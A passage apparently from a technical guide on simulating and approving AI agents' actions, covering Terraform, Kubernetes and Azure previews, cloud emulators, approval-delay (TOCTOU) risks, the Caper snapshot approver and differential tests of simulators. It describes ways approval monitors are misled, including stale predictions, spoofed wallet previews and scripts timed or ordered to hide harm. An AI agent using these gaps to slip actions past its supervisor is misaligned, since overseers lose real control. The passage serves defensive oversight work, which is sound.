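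Terraform uses plugins called providers, each containing rules for one service. Mintlify's *execution plans*, a guide to Terraform's internals, describes how a provider marks settings that the service can't change in place, such as a server's availability zone, the group of data centres in which it runs. If an agent changes the zone in the configuration, the plan shows that Terraform will destroy the server and create a new one, whereas a comparison of the old and new configuration files would show only the edited word.

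Some values don't exist yet when Terraform makes the plan. HashiCorp's sample output includes the line `id = (known after apply)`, because the provider creates the identifier along with the resource. A new server's public IP address is usually unknown at this stage too. If a firewall rule admits that address, the plan can show that the rule will change, but not which address it will let in. An adapter should report such values to the supervisor as unknown.

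A plan covers only what Terraform manages. It can show that a server will be destroyed, but it doesn't list the files that someone saved there by hand. A configuration can also make Terraform run a script when it creates a server, and the plan doesn't predict what that script will do. A plan also doesn't help if the agent deletes the server with the cloud provider's command-line tool instead of Terraform.

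Running `terraform plan` can also have side effects. A configuration can contain an `external` data source, which runs a local program while Terraform makes the plan. An agent that can write the configuration can therefore run code through the simulation, so the adapter should run `terraform plan` in a sandbox whenever an agent wrote the files.

With `-detailed-exitcode`, exit code 2 means that the plan succeeded and contains changes, so a harness that treats every nonzero code as a failure will misread it. A saved plan file contains passwords and other sensitive values in plain text, which the adapter should remove before sending the plan to a supervising model.

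### Client-side and server-side dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Users describe what they want as objects, such as a Deployment that specifies three copies of a web server, and send them to the cluster's API server. Kubernetes' command-line tool, `kubectl`, has two kinds of dry run that give quite different amounts of information.

A client-side dry run prints the object that `kubectl` would send to the API server, without sending it. It leaves out the server's validation, its default values and any changes made by admission webhooks, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019). An admission webhook is a separate program that the API server calls before accepting an object, and it can change or reject the object.

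A server-side dry run puts the request through every stage except storage, according to Kubernetes' *API Overview*. The server fills in defaults, merges the change with the existing object, calls the webhooks and returns the object it would have stored. If a company's webhook caps every Deployment at 5 copies and the agent asks for 50, the server-side dry run shows 5, while the client-side one shows 50 because it doesn't call the webhook. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends the server-side version for Knative, an extension to Kubernetes, because it also runs Knative's webhooks.

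A webhook may also change something outside the object, for example by reserving an address in a company database. A dry run that called such a webhook could make a real reservation. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, each webhook's configuration must therefore declare either `None`, meaning it has no side effects, or `NoneOnDryRun`, meaning it suppresses them during a dry run. If a webhook declares neither, the API server doesn't call it and the whole dry run fails.

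This rule sometimes blocks a dry run that would have been harmless. In a forum post titled *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of Elastic's Kubernetes software reported an error because a webhook that validates objects listed its side effects as "Unknown". Blocking the dry run is inconvenient, but it's better than guessing. The rule still depends on the webhook's declaration being true, because the API server can't check what the webhook does elsewhere. Kubernetes' built-in controllers needed a review too. *KEP-576*, the feature's design document, lists several that might have side effects, including the one that enforces resource quotas.

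An adapter for Kubernetes must include `dryRun=All` in the request, because the server carries out the change for real if `dryRun` has no value. A dry run also requires the same permissions as the real request, so the simulator can't use a read-only account. A bug in how it builds the request could therefore delete a production Deployment. A simple test that checks each outgoing request for `dryRun=All` would reduce this risk.

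Even a correct server-side dry run covers only the object in the request. In a real run, programs called controllers then act on the stored object. For a Deployment, a controller creates the Pods, the units that hold the running containers. The dry run creates no Pods, so it won't reveal a missing image or too little memory in the cluster. It also misses webhooks that act only on Pods, such as those that add a logging container to each one.

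Deletions have the same gap, with worse consequences. Kubernetes first marks an object for deletion, and controllers then clean up before the object disappears. Deleting a claim on storage can erase the disk behind it, but the dry run returns only the claim. An adapter can follow the links between objects and list what else is likely to be deleted, but someone has to write and maintain the rules for following them.

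Some fields will differ between the dry run and the real run, such as unique identifiers, creation times, generated names and the IP addresses that the server assigns to services. A test that compares the two results should ignore these fields or check only that they are present.

### Azure what-if and its false differences

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has a tool called what-if that previews changes. It compares the live resources with a file written in Bicep, Microsoft's language for describing them. Unusually, Microsoft documents many of the ways these previews go wrong.

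The best-known problem is what Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* calls "noise". Azure sets many properties automatically when it creates a resource. If the file doesn't mention one of them, what-if may list it as deleted, although the deployment will set it again. In one sample output, the supervisor sees these two lines:

```
- properties.privateEndpointVNetPolicies: "Disabled"
- tags.Owner:                             "Team A"
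```

Both deletions have the same minus sign, but the first looks like noise, since neither version of Microsoft's example file contained that property. The second is real, because Microsoft removed the tag from the file.

What-if also can't resolve `reference`, a function that reads a property of another resource. It compares the current value, such as `true`, with the unevaluated text of the expression, so it reports a change for every property set with `reference`, even when the value will stay the same. What-if also shows the unevaluated expression for a date computed with `utcNow()`, but this is more useful because a reader can see that the value isn't known yet.

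Besides these phantom effects, what-if misses some real ones, which are harder to notice. It doesn't follow template links, so resources that a file deploys through them don't appear in the results. It also stops expanding nested templates after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and labels the remaining resources "Ignore". Existing resources that the deployment won't touch get the same label, so a supervisor who reads "Ignore" as "safe" could approve a change that what-if never examined.

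Azure's what-if occasionally leaves a whole module out of its prediction because it can't evaluate part of the module outside a real deployment. Azure's command-line tool has displayed a warning when this happens since version 2.75.0, but earlier versions omit the module without any message. An adapter should require a version that displays the warning, and should treat both the warning and any limit that what-if reaches as a failed prediction for the affected resources.

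Noise has proved hard to remove. When what-if left its preview stage, *What-If for ARM Template deployments is now Generally Available* (adotfrank, 2020) reported that Microsoft had closed over 90 customer-reported issues and that users might still see noise. According to the current documentation, the result may still contain false positives. Each Azure service has its own defaults, so a general comparison needs corrections for each service. A builder could filter out known noise, but an overly broad filter could also hide a real deletion.

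### Emulated clouds

An emulator imitates a cloud service on the user's own machine. LocalStack, for example, accepts many of the same requests as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and keeps its own record of buckets, tables and users. This gives the simulator a complete shadow state that it can change freely. But unlike a database branch, an emulator runs a replacement for the provider's software, written by the emulator's developers.

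*Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, by Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, points out that calling real cloud services costs money and that their backends are opaque. People use emulators to avoid the cost, but emulators are hard to get right because their developers can't see how the real services work. The services also keep changing. *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services*, by Jaber, Jin and colleagues, says that the interface of S3, Amazon's file storage service, must continuously evolve. The team works at Amazon and maintains reference models for testing S3. Developers of an outside emulator have to follow the same changes without seeing the code.

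Shadow Executor is a tool that simulates AWS operations with LocalStack and its own substitutes, then blocks or allows the agent's action. Shadow Executor's *Simulation Fidelity Matrix* claims 60–80% fidelity for this local simulation and gives a figure for each of 26 operations. Some of them are:

| Operation | Claimed fidelity | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|
| delete a file from S3 | 95% | none |
| delete an S3 bucket | 90% | no simulation of deletion that requires a second login factor |
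| upload a file to S3 | 85% | no moves to archive storage |
| create a database server | 75% | no standby copy in a second zone |
| attach an access policy to a user | 60% | tracks the policy but doesn't enforce it |

The list of gaps is useful, but the percentages aren't, because the page doesn't describe the requests behind them, how many there were, or what counted as a correct prediction. The "60%" for attaching a policy could be the share of test requests that returned the right response, the share of features the emulator supports, or someone's rough estimate. All 26 figures are multiples of five, which would be unlikely if they were measured. They also fit poorly with the headline, since 15 of the 26 are above 80%.

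Even an honestly measured accuracy score would need to come with a description of the test set, because the score depends on which cases the set includes. Imagine that the emulator predicts every bucket deletion correctly except where the bucket requires a second login factor, where it is always wrong. If a tenth of the buckets in the test set have that requirement, it scores 90%. In a company that requires it for every bucket, it scores 0%. A buyer who saw only the 90% score would not know that the emulator fails on these buckets.

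Shadow Executor also gives a fidelity figure with each prediction. One sample result predicts `DatabaseDeleted` with a fidelity of 0.85. Nothing on the page supports reading this as an 85% chance that the prediction is right, though a supervisor will naturally read it that way. The page's own figure for deleting a database server is 90%. The page includes sample code for comparing a simulated result with a real one, so a user could measure the fidelity for their own account.

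The matrix also includes two more levels planned for later in 2026, with claimed fidelities of 95–99% and 100%. The first would run the action in a separate AWS account, which would fix many of the gaps, but that account wouldn't contain the real account's data. The second would run the action on the real account and then roll it back. The effects would happen before the rollback, which couldn't recall data that had already left the account.

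### How an unenforced policy misleads the simulator

An AWS access policy lists what a user may and may not do. The emulator's failure to enforce policies might sound like a small omission, but it can reverse a prediction. Here an agent proposes a script that first restricts a user called `backup-job` and then runs that user's nightly backup:

| Step | In the emulator | In the real account |
|---|---|---|
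| 1. attach a policy that forbids `backup-job` to upload to `backups` | the policy appears in the record | the policy takes effect |
| 2. as `backup-job`, upload `new.tar` to `backups` | the upload succeeds | AWS refuses the upload |
| 3. if the upload failed, empty `backups` and upload again | the script skips this step | the old backups disappear, and AWS refuses the second upload |

The simulator predicts one new policy and one new file. But the policy forbids uploads and not deletions, so the script actually deletes every backup and saves nothing. The supervisor gives a false clearance because the predicted changes look like a routine backup.

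The emulator correctly predicted the first operation, which is rated 60%, but mispredicted the upload, which is rated 85%. Ratings for individual operations can't capture this kind of error, because it comes from how one operation affects the next.

Policies that grant access cause a different problem, because an emulator can correctly report a new policy but miss the more important effect, which is who gains access. For example, the agent might attach a policy that lets an outside company read the payroll bucket. To predict that the company can now read the payroll, the adapter has to evaluate the new policy along with all the others that apply. AWS has a policy simulator that does this for a given user and request without carrying out the request, and calling it would be more reliable than reproducing Amazon's permission rules in an emulator. At the very least, the adapter should mark every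 result after a policy change as unverified.

### Email, payments and web pages

Before an agent sends an email, the simulator has no copy of the receiving system, but it does have the full request, including the recipients, text and attachments. It may also be able to look up related facts, such as how many people are on the `all-staff` mailing list. It can't determine whether the message will bounce or whether a recipient's mailbox will forward it outside the company. The request alone is often enough for a supervisor to decide whether to allow the email. For example, the supervisor can refuse to let the agent send salary data to a customer without knowing what the customer would do with it.

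The response to a payment request matters because the agent's next step usually depends on whether the charge went through. Many payment companies provide a test mode that simulates this response. Stripe, for example, issues separate test keys and made-up card numbers, some of which always succeed and others always fail. The simulator can send the agent's request in test mode to check whether the amount, currency and other fields are valid, and to test how the agent's code handles a refusal.

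But the result depends on the test card. If the simulator picks one that always succeeds, it will predict success for every customer, including those whose banks would refuse. Test mode also keeps its customers and payments separate from the real ones, so a request to refund a real payment fails there. An adapter could easily report that failure as a prediction that the real refund will fail.

Email services have similar features. Amazon's has test addresses that always bounce or always produce a complaint. They're useful for checking how an agent reacts to a bounce, but they can't be used to predict whether a particular customer's address will bounce. In both cases, the adapter must make sure it's in test mode. Stripe's secret test keys begin with `sk_test_`, so the adapter can refuse to run with any other key.

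Web pages are harder still, because most have no test mode. Before an agent clicks "Cancel subscription", the simulator can find the request's address and form fields in the page's code, but it can't see whether the server will cancel immediately or ask for confirmation first. Even following a link can change something, as with one-click unsubscribe links, although fetching a page shouldn't do so under web standards. Snapshots like DAPLab's restore only the local machine, so if the agent logs out during a trial run, the restored browser may hold a login that the server no longer accepts.

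When an action sends a request to an outside system, the simulator should report the request as known and the response as unknown. For example, "Charges €240 to the card ending 4417 through Stripe; result unknown; a refund is possible, but the fee may not be returned" helps a supervisor decide whether to allow the charge. "Payment succeeds" is a guess, and "no local changes" is true but dangerous because it leaves out the charge.

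An unknown response also affects everything after it. If the agent plans to charge the card and then email a receipt, the email depends on the charge. If the simulator follows both outcomes of every such call, ten calls give 1,024 possible paths. It is usually better to stop at the first response that later steps depend on, report the effects up to that point, and continue once the real response arrives.

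Builders may worry that returning "unknown" will make their simulator score poorly in tests. Counting these answers separately addresses this. If a simulator returns complete predictions for 70 of 100 actions and "unknown" for the other 30, its developers should publish both the recall for the 70 and the 30% "unknown" rate. Otherwise, a simulator that returns "unknown" for every difficult action will appear to beat one that predicts those actions and is sometimes wrong, and a simulator that returns guesses will appear to cover everything.

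## Changes between the prediction and the real action

A prediction can be correct when the simulator makes it and wrong by the time the action runs. Suppose an agent proposes `rm -r build/old` at 10:00, and the simulator correctly predicts that the command will delete three junk files. At 10:05 a colleague moves her only copy of a report into that folder. The supervisor approves the command at 10:10, and it deletes the report too.

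Two runs can also differ when nobody has changed anything on the machine between them. For example, a script might save a backup in a folder named after the date and keep only the seven newest folders. At 23:58, the simulator's run overwrites that day's folder and deletes nothing. At 00:03, the real run creates a folder for the new day and deletes the oldest one. Random numbers and network replies can also make the runs differ. A script that installs the latest version of a package may get a different version five minutes later.

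### Time of check and time of use

Security researchers call a change like the colleague's a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. In the classic case, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a file, and the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one before the program opens it. In an action simulator, the check happens when the simulator reads the system's state, and the use happens when the real action runs. The gap can be long, because a model may think for ten seconds and a human approver may be away.

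Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of this problem in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks from an existing set of agent tests covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. They judged that in 56 of them, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier and that could have changed since. This count doesn't measure how often such changes would happen in practice. Merging the read and the later step into one tool call, so that the model doesn't run in between, cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Detecting risky pairs of calls from the tools' descriptions caught at most 25% of them.

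Web pages change even when nobody is attacking them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten browser agents on pages that changed after the agent looked at them but before it clicked, and all ten made mistakes. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit an advertisement that had just loaded over the button. Three agents that selected the button itself avoided this, but they still bought a ticket after its price had risen from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600.

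A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only these two papers on the subject. At least six more appeared between July and October. One of them, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), examined 17 security advisories for three agent products in real use. The flaws have all since been fixed. In five of the advisories, an approval had stayed valid after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the script it covered.

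### The chance of a change during the delay

Let $\lambda$ be the average number of relevant changes per hour, counting only changes that would alter the predicted effects. If they arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one during a delay $t$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This follows from dividing the delay into $n$ short slices. Each slice has about a $\lambda t/n$ chance of containing a change, so the chance that none does is $(1-\lambda t/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as the slices get shorter.

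With two changes an hour and a ten-minute approval delay, $\lambda t = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, and $P$ is about 28%. A supervisor who approves 20 such actions a day would approve five or six based on an outdated prediction. If a model approves the action in 3 seconds, $P$ falls to about 0.2%. A builder can also use the formula to set an expiry time for predictions. To keep $P$ below 1% at this rate of change, the action has to start within 18 seconds of the prediction.

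Real changes are often not independent. Two changes an hour is 48 a day, and if all 48 fall within eight working hours, the rate during those hours is six an hour and $P$ is 63%. If they instead arrive in batches, as when one `git pull` updates 50 files, the formula overstates the risk. A job scheduled for 02:00 will certainly fall within any delay that spans 02:00. The state may also drift on its own, which *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies in systems that adjust themselves. If a disk fills at a steady rate, for example, the simulator could calculate when its prediction will expire.

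The agent's action and the change may also have the same cause. If an alert leads an agent to propose restarting a server, the same alert has probably led an engineer to log in and start repairing the server. Changes are then most likely when the agent acts. An attacker can also deliberately time a change to fall between the prediction and the action.

### When wallet previews expire

Attackers have used the delay between prediction and action to steal from users of cryptocurrency wallets. A blockchain is a shared record of accounts and of small programs, called contracts, that people use by sending transactions. Many wallets simulate a transaction before the user signs it and display the expected change in balance. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft in which this preview showed a tiny gain. The attackers then changed the contract's state, the victim signed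 about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet. According to SC Media's *transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets*, the victim lost several hundred thousand dollars. If the state had changed at random, twice an hour on average, the chance of a change within those 30 seconds would have been 1.7%.

Signing sooner wouldn't remove the risk, because the network processes transactions in batches called blocks, and someone else's transaction may come first in the same block. *WalletProbe* (2025) found that all ten wallet extensions with simulators were vulnerable to this, because they preview each transaction on its own. Users of an earlier preview system, *TxT* (2023), were asked to check whether the preview had expired before relying on it.

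*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) measures how much a prediction depends on recent state by re-running past blockchain transactions on the state from up to 20 blocks earlier and checking whether the estimated amount of computation changes. A builder could similarly run recorded commands on snapshots saved one, ten and sixty minutes before the commands really ran. The share of predictions that differ would be a better guide than the formula, because it doesn't assume independence.

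### Predicting again just before acting

The simplest remedy is to repeat the prediction after approval. If the two predictions match, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the supervisor sees the new prediction.

Jiang and colleagues built a lighter version of this for web pages. Their tool monitors the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. This cut the time in which a change could go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. On a page with one relevant change every ten seconds on average, the chance of a change in that time would fall from 63% to 1.3%. In tests on one agent, the tool stopped every error in 14 cases, each run ten times. It added less than 0.05 seconds per action. However, it can cancel an action unnecessarily when something harmless changes, such as an advertisement refreshing.

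In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had agents update a PostgreSQL database while other processes changed the same records. With 16 processes making changes at random times, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe in one test. Reading the record again just before writing cut this to 0.2% or less. But when the researchers made each change happen between the second reading and the write, the second reading prevented no unsafe writes.

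Repeating a slow simulation helps less, because if it takes a minute, some of its data is a minute old when it finishes. Repeating a learned simulator's prediction helps only if the simulator reads the real state again, since otherwise the model works from the same text.

### Making the action conditional

The gap closes completely only if the system that makes the change also does the check, in the same step. Many systems support this with version numbers. A web server can label each version of a resource, and a client can send the label back in an `If-Match` header with its change. If the label is out of date, the server refuses the change. Kubernetes objects have a `resourceVersion` field for the same purpose. The agent has to start again after a refusal, and the method works only if the service supports such conditions.

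Terraform applies a similar rule to saved plans. According to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, each new snapshot of Terraform's state gets a higher serial number. A saved plan includes the serial number of the snapshot it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless that number matches the current one. The number covers the whole state file, so a change to an unrelated server also makes the plan stale. It stays the same if someone makes a change outside Terraform after the plan is ready, such as resizing a server in the provider's web console.

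Version checks can refuse too much. Suppose an agent wants to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. If somebody adds an audit note to its record, the version changes but publishing is still safe. Zheng and colleagues compared version checks with a condition that lists the facts the action depends on, such as `validation=PASSED`. In this test, they made every competing change land at the worst moment:

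| Check | Unsafe writes, of all attempts | Writes blocked after a harmless change | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| read again, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| write only if nothing at all has changed | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| write only if the record's version is the same | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| write only if the listed facts still hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

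The 80% depends on the mix of harmless changes chosen for the test. The result in the last row also depends on the list being complete. In a test of five dangerous changes that weren't on the lists, such as an expired approval, the listed-facts check let all five through and the version check stopped three. The version check missed the other two because they involved a different table, for example a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete, so the record's own version never changed. The version check is the better choice for a builder who isn't sure the list is complete, though it refuses more actions.

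The harness itself should store the version number that the simulator read, since the supervisor approved a prediction based on that state. When the model had to copy the number into the call, 4.9% of writes were unsafe, because small models sometimes wrote a different number that happened to match the new version.

When a write is refused, the agent needs to know why. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and then saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, they retried it in 1.6%.

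Approvals also need conditions. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that permission prompts in coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor leave no record for a later step to check, and proposes storing the evidence the reviewer saw. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes each approval valid for one use and compares the actual changes with the approved ones. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports both how often invalid actions get through a check and how often valid ones do, because a check that refused every action would score perfectly on the first measure.

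### Fixing the date and the random numbers

The harness can give the simulation and the real run the same date and random numbers. On Linux, the `libfaketime` library can make a program read a chosen time instead of the real one. The backup script would then pick the same folder in both runs. But the real run would also write the simulation's earlier time into its logs and records.

A harness should never fix the random seed for a program that creates passwords or keys, because anyone who finds the seed can recreate them. The harness can also save a network reply during the prediction and return it again in the real run. This works well for installing the same package version in both runs, but a program that looks up an exchange rate would then trade at an old rate.

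The order of parallel processes can still differ between the simulation and the real run. Imgrund and colleagues warn that an attacker could write a script that does harm only when its processes finish in a particular order. If the script has three processes and all six possible orders are equally likely, five out of six simulations would show nothing wrong.

### Caper: run once, then keep or restore

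Committing the result of the first run, as `try` can, avoids these differences because there is no second run. Caper, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, does it for every shell command an agent proposes:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container.
2. It runs the command there with a time limit, while a tracing program logs processes, file operations and connection attempts.
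3. It holds back the printed output, so the agent can't act on it yet.
4. It writes an effects report of at most 8 KiB, which includes counts of any events it had to leave out.
5. An approving model reads the report along with the command, the user's request and the earlier conversation.

If the model approves, Caper deletes the snapshot, keeps the container as it is and passes the output to the agent. If not, it starts a new container from the snapshot and tells the agent why.

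Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of risky development requests, and on 102 tasks of their own with harmful code hidden in a tool. Each of those 102 tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code.

| | No approval | Six existing systems | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8–21.2% | 6.7% |
| Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 35.3–94.1% | 7.8% |

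Caper blocked the command in 1.0% of the safe twins. When a language model's prediction replaced the observed effects, harm stayed low, at 3.9%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, including every one that used a compiled program. An approver that can't observe what a program does can prevent harm by blocking it, but it also blocks harmless programs.

Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds. The snapshot and tracing added about 0.5 seconds to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The larger drawback was that the agent safely completed fewer SABER tasks, 48.6% with Caper compared with 57.4% without any approval. Each system ran each task once, so small differences mean little, but the drop in harm is too large to be due to chance.

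Caper disables the network because restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has left the machine. The approver still sees attempted connections. For example, one script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read a file of passwords and then tried to contact three addresses, and the approver blocked it. The report accurately describes the offline run, but it can't include anything the script would have done after a reply, such as running downloaded code. If a script deletes its cache when a download fails, the deletion happens in the container, and approving the command makes it permanent.

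Wu and colleagues suggest allowing trusted sites such as package registries, since downloads stay in the container and disappear with it. The harness would have to block uploads, because registries also accept new packages. Even a download request can carry a secret in its address. They also suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder reply. This would reveal more of what the script tries to send, but the script's later steps would depend on the made-up reply.

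### Committing over files that have changed

In Caper, the command has already changed the agent's own container, so approval doesn't copy anything over other people's work. `try`, however, applies its changes later, to files that people may still be editing. Here is what can happen if the simulator commits without checking:

| The command, in the copy | Somebody else, before the commit | Result of the commit |
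|---|---|---|
| changes one line of `settings.json` | changes a different line | the other person's edit disappears |
| creates `summary.txt` | creates another `summary.txt` | the other person's file disappears |
| deletes the folder `drafts/` | saves a new file there | the new file may disappear too |
| reads `prices.csv` and writes `invoice.csv` | corrects a price | the invoice has the old price |

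The first edit is lost because the overlay holds whole files, so the commit replaces all of `settings.json`, not just the changed line. To prevent the first three results, the simulator can save a checksum of each file and a list of each folder's contents for everything it will replace or delete, then compare them with the real ones before committing. It should check everything before it applies any change. If it checks each file as it goes and finds a conflict at file 120 of 200, the disk will already hold a mixture of old and new files.

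The invoice needs a different check, because nobody else touched `invoice.csv`. The simulator needs a list of the files the command read, which a trace can provide. But a build may read thousands of files, and blocking the commit because one log has grown would make the tool useless, so the tool's builder again has to decide which inputs matter.

Merging the two versions, as Git does, keeps both sets of edits if they are on different lines, but the result can still be broken. If the agent renames a function while a colleague adds a call to it under the old name, the merge succeeds but the program fails. The simulator's prediction didn't cover the merged version and the supervisor hasn't seen it, so the simulator should run again on it.

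Brown allows changes to the real files while an overlay is not mounted, but only if the overlay has never used options such as `redirect_dir`, `index` and `xino`, which fix its problems with renames, hard links and file numbers. A builder who turns these options on, saves the overlay's changes and mounts them again after the real files have been edited can't rely on what the overlay shows.

Even after a successful check, the simulator may overwrite changes that somebody saved just before it replaced the file, because ordinary filesystems have no equivalent of `If-Match`. For source code, the builder can avoid this by giving the agent its own Git copy of the project. The agent then shares its work with `git push`, which by default refuses to update a branch if somebody else has added commits that the agent doesn't have.

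## Testing an adapter against the real system

A developer can't foresee every hard link, mount point and server default that will make an adapter wrong. A differential test finds these errors by running the same action on the simulator and the real system, from the same starting state, and comparing the results. The real system's result is the correct answer, so a program can generate and check thousands of cases without anyone working out the answers by hand.

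### The differential test, step by step

Suppose a builder wants to test a filesystem adapter on `tidy.sh`, the script that deletes old logs and overwrites `settings.json`.

1. Make two identical copies of the starting state, A and B, with the same files, permissions, links, environment variables and software versions. Compare them before going on, since any difference at this point will later look like an error in the adapter.
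2. Run the simulator on A, save the effects it predicts, and check that A itself hasn't changed.
3. Run the script for real on B. B should be a disposable machine or a test account, because the script may do things nobody predicted.
4. Record what changed on B by comparing it with a snapshot from before the run.
5. Normalise both lists of effects, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as the time at which a file was created.
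6. Compare the lists. This sorts the effects into correct, missed and phantom ones, and those that are right except for a detail such as a file's new contents.
7. Find the cause of each mismatch.

A comparison should start with the simulated and real systems in the same state, but this step is easy to get wrong. Shadow Executor's sample code for such comparisons uploads a file to a simulated S3 bucket and then to a real one, without first giving the two buckets the same contents and settings. If the real bucket already holds `test.txt`, the real upload replaces a file while the simulated upload creates one, so the tester can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the adapter's rules or from the different starting states.

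In step 4, the recorder shouldn't share code with the simulator. If both rely on the same intercepted functions, both will miss a deletion that bypasses those functions, and the test will pass. Comparing whole disks is safer. Lamprou and colleagues did this with checksums for `try`. For a database or cloud account, the recorder can read the rows or resources back through a separate connection.

The adapter is to blame for only some of the mismatches:

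| What the tester finds | Cause | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| a second real run from the same state gives another result | chance, timing or the date | the test, which should accept every permitted result |
| A and B already differed before the run | the setup | the test |
| two values differ but mean the same thing | no rule for this field | the normalisation |
| a real effect isn't in the prediction | a missing or wrong rule | the adapter |
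| a predicted effect doesn't happen | a missing or wrong rule | the adapter |
| the simulator answered "unknown" | a surface or command it doesn't cover | nothing yet, but count it separately |

After fixing an error in the adapter, the builder should keep the case that exposed it in the test set, so that the tests will catch the error if it returns.

### Normalising too much

Even two real runs rarely match exactly. They write different times into logs and give new records different numbers, so a test without normalisation would fail constantly. But a rule that removes a harmless difference can also remove a real one. Here an agent refunds order 1001, and the simulator gets the order wrong:

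```
predicted: refund R-5001, order 1010, 40 euros, created 10:00:02
real:      refund R-7310, order 1001, 40 euros, created 10:00:09
```

The refund numbers and times don't matter. But if the tester replaces every identifier with `ID` and every time with `TIME`, the two lines match and the test passes, even though the simulator predicted a refund for the wrong customer.

A better rule renames only the identifiers that the run created. The real refund and the predicted one both become `new-1`, but the order number must match exactly because it existed before the run. Any later reference to that refund must also become `new-1`, so the test also catches a simulator that mixes up two new refunds.

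Other common rules have the same problem:

| Rule | Harmless difference it removes | Error it can hide | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore all times | the real run happened seven seconds later | a link that expires a year too early | allow creation times to differ, and compare other dates exactly |
| sort the effects | two unrelated files written in either order | a deletion before the backup instead of after it | sort only effects that don't depend on each other |
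| ignore `/tmp` | random names of temporary files | the deletion of another program's files there | ignore only files that the run both created and deleted |
| compare only paths | a log that contains the current time | `settings.json` reset to default values | compare contents, except for named fields |

An example of the choice is Harn's *fidelity.rs*, source code from a test bench for scripts that call language models. It compares a recorded run with a replay at three levels of strictness. The strictest compares every event, including its timing. The middle level ignores small timing differences but still compares file contents, commands and printed output. The loosest, for runs in which the language model's answers vary, compares only the final set of written and deleted files, the exit code of the last program the script started, and the number of calls to the language model.

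Suppose the recorded run executed `git push` and the replay executed `git push --force`, and both returned 0. The loosest level can still give a perfect score because it ignores the arguments of other programs. The middle level would report the difference.

Harn's code also has two features worth copying. It reports how many events it compared, so a reader can distinguish a perfect match over 1,000 events from one over none. It also reports a mismatch for any type of event it can't compare, instead of skipping the event. Its way of pairing events is less useful, because the two stricter levels match them by position, and one extra event near the start of the replay can make every later pair look wrong.

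A tester can check the normalisation by putting known errors into correct predictions. A small program can remove one effect, change a path or swap two order numbers, and then confirm that the comparison reports each error. If the comparison misses one, a normalisation rule is too broad.

### Running the check in *consequence*

The Python package *consequence* includes a differential test. It takes two identical copies of a project, plans the user's program on one and runs it for real on the other. It then reports on "safety" and "fidelity".

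For safety, it hashes every file's contents before and after the plan and checks that the hashes match. This catches an interceptor that let a write through to the disk. It wouldn't catch a network request or a change of permissions, which leaves the contents the same.

The fidelity check tests whether the plan predicted every real effect. In the documented example, the first line of output shows 15 planned effects and 15 real ones, but the fidelity line shows only 13 real effects. The documentation doesn't explain the difference. The check may merge repeated effects, such as three inserts into one table, or leave out a type of effect, such as reads. If it merges repeats, a plan with one insert would pass even when the real run makes three. A user should print both lists before relying on the result.

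The fidelity line measures recall, not precision, so a plan that also listed deletions that never happen could pass. The equal totals make phantom effects unlikely in this example. A few lines of Python compare the lists in both directions:

```python
from collections import Counter

def key(e):
    return (e.kind, e.target, e.detail)

planned = Counter(key(e) for e in planned_effects)
real = Counter(key(e) for e in real_effects)

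missed = real - planned
phantom = planned - real
```

`Counter` counts how often each effect occurs, so one insert doesn't match three. The tester has to normalise the paths first because the two runs happen in different folders.

The documentation also doesn't specify how the check records the real run. The package has an audit mode, which lets effects happen and logs them. If the check uses that mode, the same interceptors record both runs, so a file deletion by a C extension would appear in neither list. Comparing snapshots of the second copy from before and after its run would reveal the deletion.

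### Replaying recorded calls in AgentOrch

*AGENTORCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator of business services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. The benchmark has 650 company procedures, which use 64 tools. Each procedure has several variations in its inputs and conditions, for a total of 3,220 variations. The team ran the correct workflow for each variation on the real services and recorded the calls and their results. They then replayed the recorded calls one at a time in the simulator, without a language model, and scored each replay against the recording.

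| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| the same tools | 97.20% |
| the same order | 97.20% |
| no unexpected failure | 97.20% |
| the same branches | 97.20% |
| the same required arguments | 99.97% |
| **Execution trace** (average of the five above) | **97.75%** |
| **Side effects** | **99.32%** |

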